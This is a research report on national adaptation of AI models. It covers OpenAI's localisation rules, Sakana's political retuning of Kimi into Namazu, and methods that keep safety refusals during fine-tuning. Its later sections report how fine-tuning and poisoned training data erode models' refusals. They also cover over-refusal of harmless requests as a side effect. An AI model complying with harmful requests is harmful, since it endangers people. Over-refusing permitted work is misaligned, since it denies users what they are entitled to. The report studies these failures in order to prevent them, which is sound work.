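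*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines six studies of whether state media affects models. In one, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of an open model on media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, and the model gave more positive answers about China's political institutions and leaders. They also found that commercial models answered more favourably about those institutions in Chinese than in English. Of all these experiments, the pretraining one is the closest match to national adaptation, but it concerns subjects that state media write about. It doesn't show whether the same text would also change a model's answers on other subjects, such as medicine or foreign crime policy.

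Comparing existing models from different countries can't settle this question either. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* finds that a model's answers vary with its region of origin, but notes that region affects the training data, the supported languages and the moderation rules all at once.

A direct experiment would continue pretraining three copies of one base model. The first would train on a national corpus as collected, the second on the same corpus with state media and opinion pieces replaced by factual text in the same language, and the third on an equal amount of text in that language from outside the country. All three would then receive identical post-training. Researchers would ask them, in both the national language and English, about subjects that the removed articles did not cover, and would repeat the training with different random seeds. If only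 the first copy's answers changed, the likely cause would be the slant of the corpus. If all three changed in the same way, the cause would more likely be the language or the further training itself.

A second experiment could vary the share of curated answers about customs in the fine-tuning data from 100% down to 1%. Graham and colleagues tested only 100% and 50%. National projects probably use much smaller shares, and the effect on other subjects might disappear at shares well above 1%.

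Nobody appears to have published either experiment in full. The closest evidence on small shares of training data is mixed. Tice and colleagues changed a model's choices with invented documents that made up only about 1% of the data, but Seawell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on helpful answers removed much of the compassion they were studying. A slant in a national corpus could therefore affect a model even when the corpus is a small share of its training data, or later training could remove much of the slant.

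## What counts as preserved alignment when local law or values differ from the original rules?

An adapted model can behave differently from the original and still be aligned, because some differences are the purpose of adapting it. For example, a justice ministry wants its assistant to stop quoting American eviction law to its citizens. A test that counted every changed answer as a loss would give the model a lower score the more successfully the ministry adapted it. The changes that matter for alignment are those that affect people's protections or the balance of the facts they receive, and people disagree about whether a country's law can justify them.

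### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example from the ministry's assistant | What it means for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Better local knowledge | It gives the country's own notice period for a tenancy instead of California's | An improvement in accuracy |
| Different manners | It uses the formal form of address and softens bad news | No loss, if the content stays the same |
| Legally required omission | It leaves out the name of a child in a custody case | Depends on the law and on whether users know about the omission |
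| Change to protections or to the balance of facts | It stops telling tenants of state-owned flats that they can appeal against eviction | A loss here, though a change of this kind can also be a repair |

The total number of changed answers is of little use unless the changes are sorted this way. Suppose a tester puts 1,000 questions to both models and 120 answers differ. If 75 of them now follow local law, 33 are more formal and 12 leave out names that a court has sealed, the ministry has little to worry about. Another model might differ on only 20 answers and be much worse, because all 20 leave out a right of appeal.

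Some cases are hard to classify. In a country where wives are customarily expected to consult their husbands, an assistant might add that advice when a woman asks how to file for divorce. The developers may consider this polite, but it could discourage her from using a legal right. A useful check is whether someone who relies on the adapted answer would know the same facts and have the same options as someone who relies on the original.

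Companies already accept that one model may treat different groups differently. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe principles, added in December 2025, for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, the model should refuse violent or sexualised role-play with a teenager, even where it might agree to the same request from an adult. OpenAI does not regard the stricter answer as a departure from its rules, because it chose and published the difference.

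### What OpenAI lets a country change

OpenAI's rules for national versions of ChatGPT are based on its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, while even a hint from the context can override a guideline, such as the default tone. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), objectivity falls between the two, as a user-level default that only an explicit instruction can override.

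Separately, OpenAI commits to "red-line principles" in every deployment. It rules out using its models for severe harms such as terrorism, persecution, mass surveillance and the creation of weapons of mass destruction. It also rules out manipulation, targeted exclusion and "eroding participation in civic processes".

For its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, OpenAI adds that localisation should never override any principle above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". A country could therefore have a more formal ChatGPT, because formality is a guideline, but it could have a less objective one only to comply with the law. The clause doesn't limit which laws count or how much they can change. The exception does not extend to the red lines, so a law that ordered OpenAI to help persecute a minority would still conflict with them.

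The exception has a practical purpose, since a company that breaks a country's law may be fined or blocked there. One of the three goals OpenAI lists for the Model Spec is to protect its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm.

In February 2026, OpenAI published a policy on how these rules apply to localised models. The red lines are the same everywhere. In ChatGPT, localisation may affect language and tone, but "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires an omission, OpenAI promises to state in each affected response what type of information was removed and why, without revealing the information itself. It also promises to identify anything added.

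The February policy is stricter than the October 2025 wording. It repeats the rule that localisation cannot override binding principles, but not the broad exception for legal compliance. It now covers legal requirements in its promise about omissions and additions, under which ChatGPT may leave something out for legal reasons but must tell the user.

OpenAI can't fully keep its promise to preserve the balance of facts while making every omission that a law might require, because leaving out true statements is one of the easiest ways to change that balance. The notice is a compromise: it tells readers that something is missing, so they can look for it elsewhere.

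The policy does not specify whether "legal requirements" include an informal request from a ministry as well as a statute or a court order. It also does not specify what OpenAI would do if a government prohibited the notice itself.

The notice may also be harder to provide than it seems. A separate filter that removes a passage can put a notice in its place, but if developers train the model itself to avoid a subject, there may be no removed passage to trigger one. The model would have to learn to report its own omissions, and someone would have to test whether it did so reliably.

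OpenAI's March 2026 explanation describes a commitment never to use system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity" in products such as ChatGPT. That covers a hidden instruction to favour the government, but not the unintended shifts in political outlook that can follow from training on local material.

### Who the rules cover

The strictest promises apply only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages but does not require companies that build on its models, and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the same principles. If the justice ministry built its own assistant on an OpenAI model, the red lines and OpenAI's usage policies would still apply, but the ministry could instruct the assistant to present only the government's view of a disputed border. A ministry that downloaded an open model could go further and train that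 view into the weights.

OpenAI drew a similar line between facts and presentation for individual users. *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings that let people adjust the tone of ChatGPT's answers and says that these controls "don't change the facts". However, users choose their personal settings and can switch them off, while a citizen using a national version may not have chosen its settings and may not know what they are.

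OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announces a revised Model Spec organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also added a default on following relevant social norms. This default could bring local customs into ordinary conversations without any agreement with a government. Its effect will depend largely on whose norms count as relevant when a citizen disagrees with the majority, or the majority disagrees with the state.

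OpenAI's summary of the October changes, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists new guidance on context, memory, personalisation and oversight, but no change to localisation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them "philosophically and practically similar". Both sources suggest that the exception for legal compliance remains, but neither confirms it. A government negotiating a localised product should check the current clause, because a small change in wording could change what the law may remove.

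### Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

When OpenAI published its policy in February 2026, it was already testing a localised ChatGPT with students in Estonia. The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, its product for educational institutions, and uses the local curriculum and teaching approaches. The announcement includes no results on learning, accuracy, refusals or political balance.

Even good results from Estonia would answer only part of the question, because adapting a model to a curriculum and teaching approach mainly adds local knowledge and changes how it interacts with students. Neither change normally requires the model to hide anything from them. History lessons could be an exception, so a useful evaluation would ask the Estonian version and ordinary ChatGPT the same questions about the Soviet period, in both Estonian and Russian.

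The October 2025 wording also leaves some doubt about which promises apply to ChatGPT Edu, because it is a product for institutions. Administrators of institutional subscriptions do not have to follow the extra principles for consumer products, but OpenAI could still apply them to the changes it makes itself. The pilot would be a good opportunity to make that clear.

A localised ChatGPT discussed for the United Arab Emirates would be a harder test, because the country does not allow political parties and restricts criticism of its rulers. OpenAI does not name the Emirates in its policy and mentions only that it is exploring pilots with other countries. Its release notes, as copied by Releasebot, refer to "UAE inference residency", but this concerns where the model runs and is not evidence that its behaviour is localised.

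For either country, OpenAI would have to publish the same evidence: how often the local version omitted something, which law required each omission, and whether the notice appeared each time. Outside researchers could then ask both versions the same questions and look for omissions without a notice.

### Sakana Namazu

The clearest case of a developer changing a model's political behaviour for one country is Namazu, a model from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Sakana launched its chat service with Namazu in March 2026 and later released an updated version for other companies to build on. The updated version is based on Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

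Sakana AI used its own data to adapt Kimi to Japanese language and business, and tuned it to refuse less often on certain topics and to limit bias. According to Sakana AI, its chief scientist, Takuya Akiba, said in a 2026 talk that the changes reduce "geopolitical bias", improve the model's understanding of Japanese culture, and teach it to communicate and think in ways that feel more natural to Japanese users. The adapted model, Namazu, therefore combines better local knowledge and a different communication style with a deliberate change to the balance of facts it presents.

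The company compared Namazu with Kimi K2.6 on six tests:

| Test | What it measures | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AIME26 | Competition mathematics | High performance kept |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | High performance kept |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Coding | High performance kept |
| JFBench | Following instructions in Japanese | Better than Kimi |
| In-house translation test | Japanese and English, including honorifics and Japanese names | Better than Kimi |
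| FairPoliticsQA, also in-house | Neutrality between countries' values | 34.10% → 56.30% |

The general results are encouraging because the adapted model is compared with the one Sakana started from. But "high performance kept" could include a small loss, and the three general tests would not detect losses in other languages or in citing sources, like those in the legal experiments.

Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu* also reports that a medical company's search tool for doctors, which uses the model, correctly answered 96.8% and 96.4% of the text-only questions on two recent Japanese medical licensing exams. These scores don't show what adaptation added, because the tool looks up medical papers and there is no comparable score for Kimi.

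The FairPoliticsQA result bears most directly on alignment. The 22.2-point rise is large enough that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it, even if the test had only 200 questions. It is less certain what the test measures, because Sakana both designed it and trained the model to be more neutral. If the training examples resembled the test questions, the score could exaggerate the improvement on other political subjects. Even after the rise, Namazu scored 56.30%, well short of the test's own standard.

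Sakana AI says the benchmark tests whether answers avoid favouring any one country's values. But it also presents the gain as evidence that the model is better at answering with Japanese knowledge and context in mind. These goals differ because a model that learns a great deal about Japan could become neutral or come to prefer Japan's position.

The announcement's English and Japanese versions also differ slightly. The English version describes reducing "unnecessary refusals" on certain topics, while the Japanese version refers only to avoiding answers on particular topics and has no word for "unnecessary". An outsider would want to check whether the refusals were unnecessary, but the announcement doesn't name the topics or give refusal rates before and after the change.

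### A loss of alignment or a repair?

Namazu has lost some of Kimi's alignment if Kimi is strictly the standard, because it now answers questions that Kimi avoided. Most Japanese users would probably say the change fixed a flaw in Kimi.

Some of Kimi's behaviour may stem from China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Sakana has not linked particular refusals to those rules, but its emphasis on geopolitical bias and national values suggests that some refusals concerned politically sensitive subjects. Refusals that Moonshot needs to comply with Chinese law would serve no legal purpose in Japan.

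Whether removing a refusal is good should depend on whom the refusal protects, not just on where it came from. For example, a Chinese developer may train its model to refuse both to discuss a political protest and to give instructions for making nerve gas. The first refusal mainly shields a government from discussion, so removing it gives people information about public affairs and is a repair, provided that accurate and balanced answers take its place. Removing the second would be a loss, because it protects people from harm in every country.

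Namazu meets part of this standard. Sakana reports that the model refuses less often on certain topics and is more neutral. Together, these results are stronger evidence than fewer refusals alone, because a model that answered every political question with propaganda would also have a low refusal rate. However, the announcement does not mention a test of harmful requests, so it is unclear whether the tuning affected only political subjects.

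Joad and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal are linked, which suggests that weakening one kind might weaken others. During Thomson's development, training for political balance came with weaker resistance to adversarial prompts. Neither result shows that Namazu became less safe, but both are reasons to check by giving Namazu and Kimi a few hundred harmful requests in Japanese, Chinese and English.

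The neutrality claim needs a similar check on subjects in which Japan has a stake, such as the islands that Japan calls the Senkakus and China calls the Diaoyu, the islands that Japan calls Takeshima and South Korea calls Dokdo, and Japan's conduct in the Second World War. A repaired model would set out each side's claims and evidence in Japanese as fairly as in Chinese or Korean. If Namazu became more open about China but more evasive about Japan, Sakana would have replaced one country's restrictions with another's.

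### The case for universal limits

A government can write laws to protect itself from its citizens as well as to protect them. An assistant that follows every law therefore protects people least in countries where they have the most reason to fear the state. An official there could use the model to search millions of messages for signs of disloyalty, which would once have taken thousands of informers. This risk is the strongest argument for limits that no local law can change. OpenAI takes this position on its red lines because it considers human safety and human rights "paramount".

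Supporters of national choice can reply that, at present, a private company in another country often writes the universal rules. Few of the people affected had any say in them. OpenAI accepts that many questions about model behaviour have "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and says it does not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

This is a good argument against a long list of universal rules, but it is weaker against a short one. Nearly every country has outlawed torture and genocide, at least on paper, so a company that refuses to assist with them is not imposing a view that only Americans hold. The argument is stronger against a company's rules on blasphemy, insults, nudity or how to describe a national hero.

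A company that won't build what a government requires can also obey the law by staying out of the country. Sakana is not offering Namazu in the European Union, the United Kingdom or Switzerland while it works to comply with their data protection rules. A developer could likewise withhold a product from a country whose laws required it to cross a red line. People there would lose access to a useful product, but the developer would avoid helping to build a harmful assistant.

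### The case for national self-determination

Democracies disagree about the limits of free speech. Some ban Holocaust denial, some bar newspapers from naming suspects before trial, and the United States generally allows both. A country that has debated such a rule and passed it through an elected parliament has a strong claim that an assistant used by its citizens should respect it. The original model's defaults are not neutral, because they reflect its developer's choices, often made with the law and customs of the developer's own country in mind.

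Governments make this claim in practice. OpenAI reports that they ask for "sovereign AI they can build with us", not just a translated system. Lu and colleagues are similarly concerned about foreign control over the treatment of national history. When Sakana AI announced a defence subsidiary in November 2026, it argued that domestic companies rooted in Japan's society, language and geography strengthen the country's "AI sovereignty". It is also preparing Sawara, a model series it will train from scratch because this gives it "full control".

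The best reply is that self-determination belongs to a people and not only to its government. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, begins with the right of all peoples to determine their political status. It also protects the right to seek and receive information, which states may restrict only by law and only where necessary for purposes such as national security or other people's rights. People can't freely choose their political future if the state decides which choices they may read about, so a law that hides information about the opposition weakens its defenders' appeal to self-determination.

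Supporters of national choice can answer that even democracies sometimes restrict political groups to protect themselves. Germany's Constitutional Court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. A foreign company is poorly placed to judge whether such a ban is a reasonable defence of democracy or an abuse of power, but it can still tell users that the ban exists and that the law has limited the model's answer.

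Neither side objects to most of what adaptation changes, such as stating local tenancy law correctly or using a more formal tone. They disagree about omissions and protections. On these, the case for letting each country choose is strongest when an open political process produced the rule, the rule protects identifiable people, and users can see that it applies. The case is weakest when officials impose the rule in secret to protect themselves.

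### A question about a banned party

Suppose a court in the ministry's country has banned the Northern Party, which wants independence for one region. The court found that party leaders had paid for violent attacks. The party denied this, and some foreign lawyers criticised the trial. A law now prohibits distributing the party's programme. Three people turn to the ministry's assistant for help:

| Request | Universal standard | National standard |
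|---|---|---|
| A student asks what the party wanted and why the court banned it | Gives the programme, the court's reasons, the party's denial and the criticism of the trial | Gives the court's reasons, the denial and the criticism, but leaves out the programme |
| A citizen asks how to join | Explains that membership is a crime, gives the penalty and describes lawful ways to challenge the ban | Gives the same legal information |
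| An official uploads private messages and asks which writers sound like supporters | Refuses, because this could assist persecution | Helps if national law authorises the search |

OpenAI's policy combines the two standards. It would allow the omission in the answer to the student if the law required it, but the assistant would have to disclose the omission, for example by saying that a law on banned organisations prevents it from describing the party's programme. For the official's request, the red lines would override even a national law that authorised the search.

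The student's question also shows why an accuracy test isn't enough. Suppose the original model's answer contains eight true statements, four supporting the ban and four giving the party's aims or criticising the ban. If the adapted model leaves out three of the four on the party's side, the remaining statements are all still true, but that side's share of the answer falls from 50% to 20%. A notice would not restore the balance, but the student would at least know that the answer was incomplete.

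The law might require only some of those omissions. In this example, it bans distributing the programme but not discussing the trial. If the assistant also leaves out the foreign lawyers' criticism, it has gone beyond the law, and even a supporter of the national standard should count that as a loss. The same is true if it refuses to discuss the region's language or the elections held there before the party existed. Training could easily produce this overreach, because a model that learns from examples to avoid the party may also learn to avoid everything associated with it.

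Developers can therefore test part of the question without settling the dispute. They can have local lawyers list exactly what the law requires the assistant to omit, then ask the original and adapted models about the party, the region, the trial and similar parties that remain legal. Benchmarks of culturally specific safety can add other sensitive subjects. Any omission that isn't on the list is a loss under both standards. Test scores can't justify the omissions that are on the list, so the ministry still has to defend the law itself.

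## Which training methods keep more of the original model?

Mixing examples of refusals into the new training data is the best-supported way to keep a model's refusals, and it takes few examples. General ability is harder to protect, because the methods that keep more of it usually teach the model less about the new language or law. Studies of language adaptation mostly cover ability, so for evidence on refusals a national project has to rely mostly on English experiments with mathematics, code and everyday questions.

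Each method holds something steady while the rest of the model changes:

| Method | What it holds steady | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Answers to stored examples | Old training data or a good imitation |
| Weight penalty | The weights that matter most to old behaviour | An estimate of each weight's importance |
| LoRA | The original weights, beneath a small trained addition | Nothing extra |
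| Interpolation | Part of the original value of every weight | The original weights |
| Example selection | The size of the push from each example | Extra computing to measure the push |
| Reinforcement learning | The answers the model already tends to give | A way to score new answers |

### Replaying refusals

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated a model's loss of its refusals to harmful requests as ordinary forgetting. They borrowed six methods from continual learning, the study of how to train one model on a series of tasks. They safety-trained base models on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that only looked harmful. Then they used LoRA to fine-tune the models on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or Python code.

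The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B, in percent. "Harmful" is the harmful compliance rate, averaged over three sets of requests.

| Method | Mathematics: harmful | Score | Sentiment: harmful | Score | Code: harmful | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
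| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

DER, A-GEM and Refresh Learning, the three safest methods, all store some of the safety examples, equal to 5% of the new training set. DER, short for dark experience replay, also stores the scores that the aligned model gave to each possible next token. It then minimises

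loss on the new task + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖²,

where x is a stored harmful request, z is the aligned model's scores for it and f(x) is the current model's. The scores record how strongly the model leaned towards refusing, which the text of a refusal does not. A-GEM uses its stored examples as a check on each training step. If a step would make the refusals less likely, A-GEM removes the part of the step that conflicts with them.

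Alssum and colleagues consider DER the best method overall. On clean data, A-GEM did about as well, with slightly better task scores. But when the team replaced a tenth of the mathematics examples with harmful ones, harmful compliance was 2.3% with DER, 16.6% with A-GEM and 76.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. Cutting DER's stored examples from 250 to 50 raised its rate only to 3.5%. A ministry that trains on real questions from the public might need this protection, while one that writes all its own examples may not.

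DER's drawback was over-refusal. In the runs with some harmful data, the DER models refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. LwF stores no safety data and instead keeps the model's internal state close to the original's on the new examples. The LwF models refused at most 3% of these requests, but their compliance rate rose to 55.6% when a fifth of the examples were harmful.

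These results may overstate how well replay would work in practice. Alssum and colleagues replayed the data that had taught their models to refuse, but a ministry adapting a Llama or Qwen assistant doesn't have the developer's safety data. It can make a substitute by writing harmful requests and recording the original model's answers. Researchers did much the same when they restored Tiny Aya's Korean refusals with a few dozen of the model's own refusals. The substitute is only as good as the original model's refusals in the target language. Meta's assistant refused so rarely in Basque that a Basque project would have almost nothing to record and would have to write or translate refusals instead.

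Replaying general text works on the same principle and protects the model's abilities, as the English text did in the Basque experiment. LegalOne imitated replay without the original data by choosing familiar documents.

### Penalising changes to important weights

EWC, or elastic weight consolidation, needs no stored examples during the new training. It estimates beforehand how important each weight is to the old behaviour and then minimises

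loss on the new task + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,original)²,

where θᵢ is a weight and Fᵢ its importance, measured by how sharply the old loss responds to it. Suppose one weight has an importance of 10 and another 0.1. Moving the first by 0.2 adds 0.2λ to the loss, and moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.002λ, so training should make most of its changes in weights like the second.

In practice the penalty worked poorly for refusals. With it, the model still complied with 44.8% of harmful requests after mathematics training, and after code training the penalty cut the coding score by more than half. This may be because a weight's importance changes during training. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, harmless fine-tuning made refusals much more sensitive, so an estimate of importance made before training could be badly out of date by the end.

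### LoRA and averaging

Many developers expect LoRA to limit forgetting. *Made in Hungary* (2026) examines three models adapted to Hungarian, one of which used LoRA for that reason. All three improved in Hungarian but lost some of their original ability, and the size of this tradeoff varied with the model and the task. The LoRA project based its expectation on Li and Lee's experiment with Traditional Chinese. *Made in Hungary* points out that this experiment found only that LoRA causes less forgetting than full training, not that it prevents forgetting entirely.

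Thede and colleagues measured the same trade-off in their legal experiments. They fine-tuned mid-sized assistants with different LoRA ranks and compared how much general ability each kept and how well it did on legal tasks, relative to full fine-tuning. Higher ranks improved the legal results but increased forgetting. Raising the learning rate on a Llama model had the same effect.

Thede and colleagues also tried interpolation, the weighted averaging of original and adapted weights that ElChat relies on. As before, α is the adapted model's share, from 0 (the original) to 1 (fully adapted). They mainly used TIES, a refinement that blends in only the largest weight changes and resolves conflicts in their direction. They also tested plain averaging and DARE, which drops some changes at random. Every version that kept more general ability lost some legal performance. Preference optimisation after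 merging recovered part of this loss but didn't remove the trade-off.

A toy model with two weights shows why. Suppose legal training moves both weights, a and b, from 0 to 1. Weight a affects only law, while b affects law and everything else. The legal score is 60 + 12a + 8b, and the general score is 80 − 10b².

| α | Legal score | General score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 80.0 |
| 0.25 | 65 | 79.4 |
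| 0.5 | 70 | 77.5 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 74.4 |
| 1 | 80 | 70.0 |

Merging can look attractive because a model with a quarter of the legal gain loses only 0.6 points of general ability. But averaging moves both weights together. If a developer could keep the change to a and undo the change to b, the model would score 72 in law and still have 80 in general ability. Averaging reaches 72 in law only when α is 0.6, which lowers general ability to 76.4. The selective approach can't go beyond 72, though, because the last eight legal points come from the change to b.

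### Restoring some layers and not others

Nobody knows in advance which of a real model's billions of weights behave like a and which like b, but developers can look for layers that behave like one or the other. Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, tried this with language adaptation. They continued pretraining Google's Gemma 3 4B base model on 32 languages from five families, first as one model trained on 25 billion tokens and then as five separate models, one per family, trained on 5 billion tokens each.

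To locate the damage, researchers took the model trained on all 32 languages and restored the original weights in six of its 34 layers at a time. Both tests are scored from 0 to 100, and the translation score measures how closely short strings of characters in the model's translation match those in a reference translation.

| Layers restored | Change in reading comprehension | Change in translation |
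|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 10 to 15 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 27 to 32 | +0.4 | −18.5 |

Restoring layers 10 to 15 helped reading most but harmed translation, so the same changes to the weights can hurt one task and help another. The result also qualifies the idea that both languages share stable middle layers, because continued pretraining changed those layers and somewhat reduced the model's comprehension.

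Ahuja and Blevins then compared ways of protecting the chosen layers. They protected layers 10 to 15 for the reading test and layers 5 to 10 for translation, so in each row with protected layers, the two scores come from different models.

| Model | Reading comprehension | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9 | 33.3 |
| All 32 languages | 60.2 | 53.7 |
| All 32, layers restored afterwards | 66.1 | 54.7 |
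| One family each | 69.6 | 44.1 |
| One family, layers frozen | 71.1 | 43.1 |
| One family, penalty on moving the layers | 71.3 | 42.7 |
| One family, layers restored afterwards | 71.2 | 45.2 |
| Average of the five family models | 71.1 | 47.3 |

Freezing, penalising and restoring worked equally well for reading, within the margin of error. For translation, only restoring helped on average. Restoring is also the most convenient method, because a developer can train normally, try restoring different layers and keep the best result. The gap between the all-language model and the family models is harder to interpret, because each family model was trained on a fifth as much text and on a different schedule.

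The best layers to restore also depend on the model. The one trained on Austronesian languages, such as Indonesian and Samoan, gave blank answers to more than half of the translation prompts. Restoring layers 27 to 32 raised its score from 25.0 to 40.3, although restoring the same layers had done the most harm in the all-language model. Whichever method Ahuja and Blevins used, the family models scored below the original in reading comprehension on 22 related languages that were not in the training text. A country with minority languages related to its official one should therefore test those too.

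This is direct evidence on language adaptation, but it comes from one small base model. The tests included no harmful requests, so a ministry can't use the results to decide which layers to restore to recover refusals.

Developers can also merge models during training. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024) describes Branch-and-Merge, in which developers train copies of a model on different portions of the text, merge them and continue training from the result. Together with replay, this reduced forgetting in models adapted to Bulgarian and German. A Bulgarian model built from Llama 3 8B scored 10.8% higher than Meta's own assistant in Bulgarian and 1.3% higher in English. Adding a language evidently doesn't always lower the English average, at least when the original model knows the language poorly and the developers have good data.

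### Adding alignment back, or subtracting harm

Combining weight changes, the method behind the chat vector that restored many refusals in Basque, also works with subject knowledge. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) takes versions of Llama 3 8B specialised in medicine or finance and combines their weight changes with those from Meta's post-training. The experiments do not cover law or a new language, so the Basque, Welsh and Swahili results are still more relevant to a national project.

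*Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) subtracts bad behaviour from a small part of the model instead of adding good behaviour. It first looks for the attention heads that matter most in each language. (An attention head is one of the parallel units that carry information between tokens, and a model with 8 billion weights has about 1,000.) To find these heads, the researchers give the model solved examples with the answers shuffled, restore one head's normal activity, and measure how much this helps the model find the right answer.

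They then fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful questions and answers. The difference between the harmful copy and the original is the harm vector, H. They set it to zero everywhere except in the output weights of the chosen heads and subtract it:

W_safe = W − λH.

This changes about 3% of the weights. In one version, Banerjee and colleagues used the heads that mattered in at least three-quarters of their 12 languages, so one edit served all of them. The table shows the percentage of requests that models complied with in MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in many languages.

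| Model | English | Chinese | Thai | Bengali | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 → 26 | 51 → 20 | 49 → 34 | 34 → 32 | 52 → 22 |
| Qwen2 7B | 35 → 25 | 23 → 10 | 26 → 8 | 14 → 11 | 47 → 34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 35 → 12 | 37 → 8 | 33 → 28 | 20 → 2 | 10 → 4 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 21 → 4 | 22 → 4 | 21 → 20 | 16 → 15 | 26 → 22 |

The edit helped in every language shown, though sometimes only slightly. But on the team's own set of requests, it made Phi-3.5 less safe in several languages. In Thai, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 5% to 16%. General knowledge scores barely changed, with Llama's falling from 73.0 to 72.9. However, the general tests covered only knowledge and truthfulness, so they would not detect a rise in over-refusal or a loss of tool use.

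Banerjee and colleagues used Soteria to edit ordinary assistants, not nationally adapted ones. A ministry could try using it to repair a model after its own training, but the ministry would first have to deliberately build a harmful model and keep that model secure.

### Leaving out the examples that push hardest

The methods so far accept the training data as given. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, asked whether some harmless examples do more damage than others. For each example they measured the gradient norm,

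G = ‖∇L(x, y; θ)‖,

which is how strongly the example pushes on the weights. They fine-tuned two assistants on 3,000 everyday instructions, chosen in three different ways, and measured harmful compliance:

| Model | Before training | Largest gradients | Random choice | Middling gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

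All three sets were the same size, so the safer result does not come from training on less data. Most of the examples with the largest gradients had very short answers, such as a single label, where the assistant would normally have written several sentences. Training on them also moved the models' predictions closer to those of the base model, which suggests that these examples undo some of the post-training.

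The full method works batch by batch. It drops examples with an unusually high or low loss, measures the gradients of the rest, and trains on the fifth of the batch closest to the median. Bach and colleagues applied it while training models on four tasks in a row: everyday instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. These are average harmful compliance rates over the four stages, in percent:

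| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random fifth of the examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Penalty on changed predictions | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Middling gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

O-LoRA gives each new task its own LoRA addition and keeps the additions from overlapping. Selection by gradient had the lowest rate in all three models, but its rate in Llama varied so much between stages that its lead over O-LoRA in that model is uncertain. Its average task scores were similar to or higher than those of ordinary fine-tuning, at 60.9 against 59.1 in Qwen2.5 and 46.4 against 46.5 in Llama. Choosing the smallest gradients made the models even safer but lowered task performance by up to two points.

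This seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, who found that removing unusual examples hardly helped. Both results could be true, because Guo and colleagues ranked examples by how much their effect conflicted with safety, while Bach and colleagues ranked them by how strongly they affected the model. In both studies, carefully chosen harmless examples still weakened refusals.

The method needs no safety data, so a ministry that has none could use it, but it requires 51% more computation. It could also work against the purpose of adaptation. Examples about an unfamiliar statute, or in a language the model predicts badly, are likely to have a high loss or a large gradient, so a filter that keeps only a fifth of the data might remove the local knowledge first. Bach and colleagues trained on English tasks that the models already knew fairly well, so this problem would not appear in their scores.

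### Learning from the model's own answers

Models often forget less when trained with reinforcement learning than when fine-tuned on written answers. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers to the new task have moved from the original model's. The researchers measured this distance with KL divergence, the same kind of calculation that SafeLM used to compare its student models' probabilities with their teacher's. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across the experiments, even though the researchers measured it only on the new task.

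Reinforcement learning keeps the model close to the original because it trains the model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the better ones more likely. The model therefore tends to favour good answers that it already gave occasionally. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains it to copy answers from another source, however unlikely it was to write them itself.

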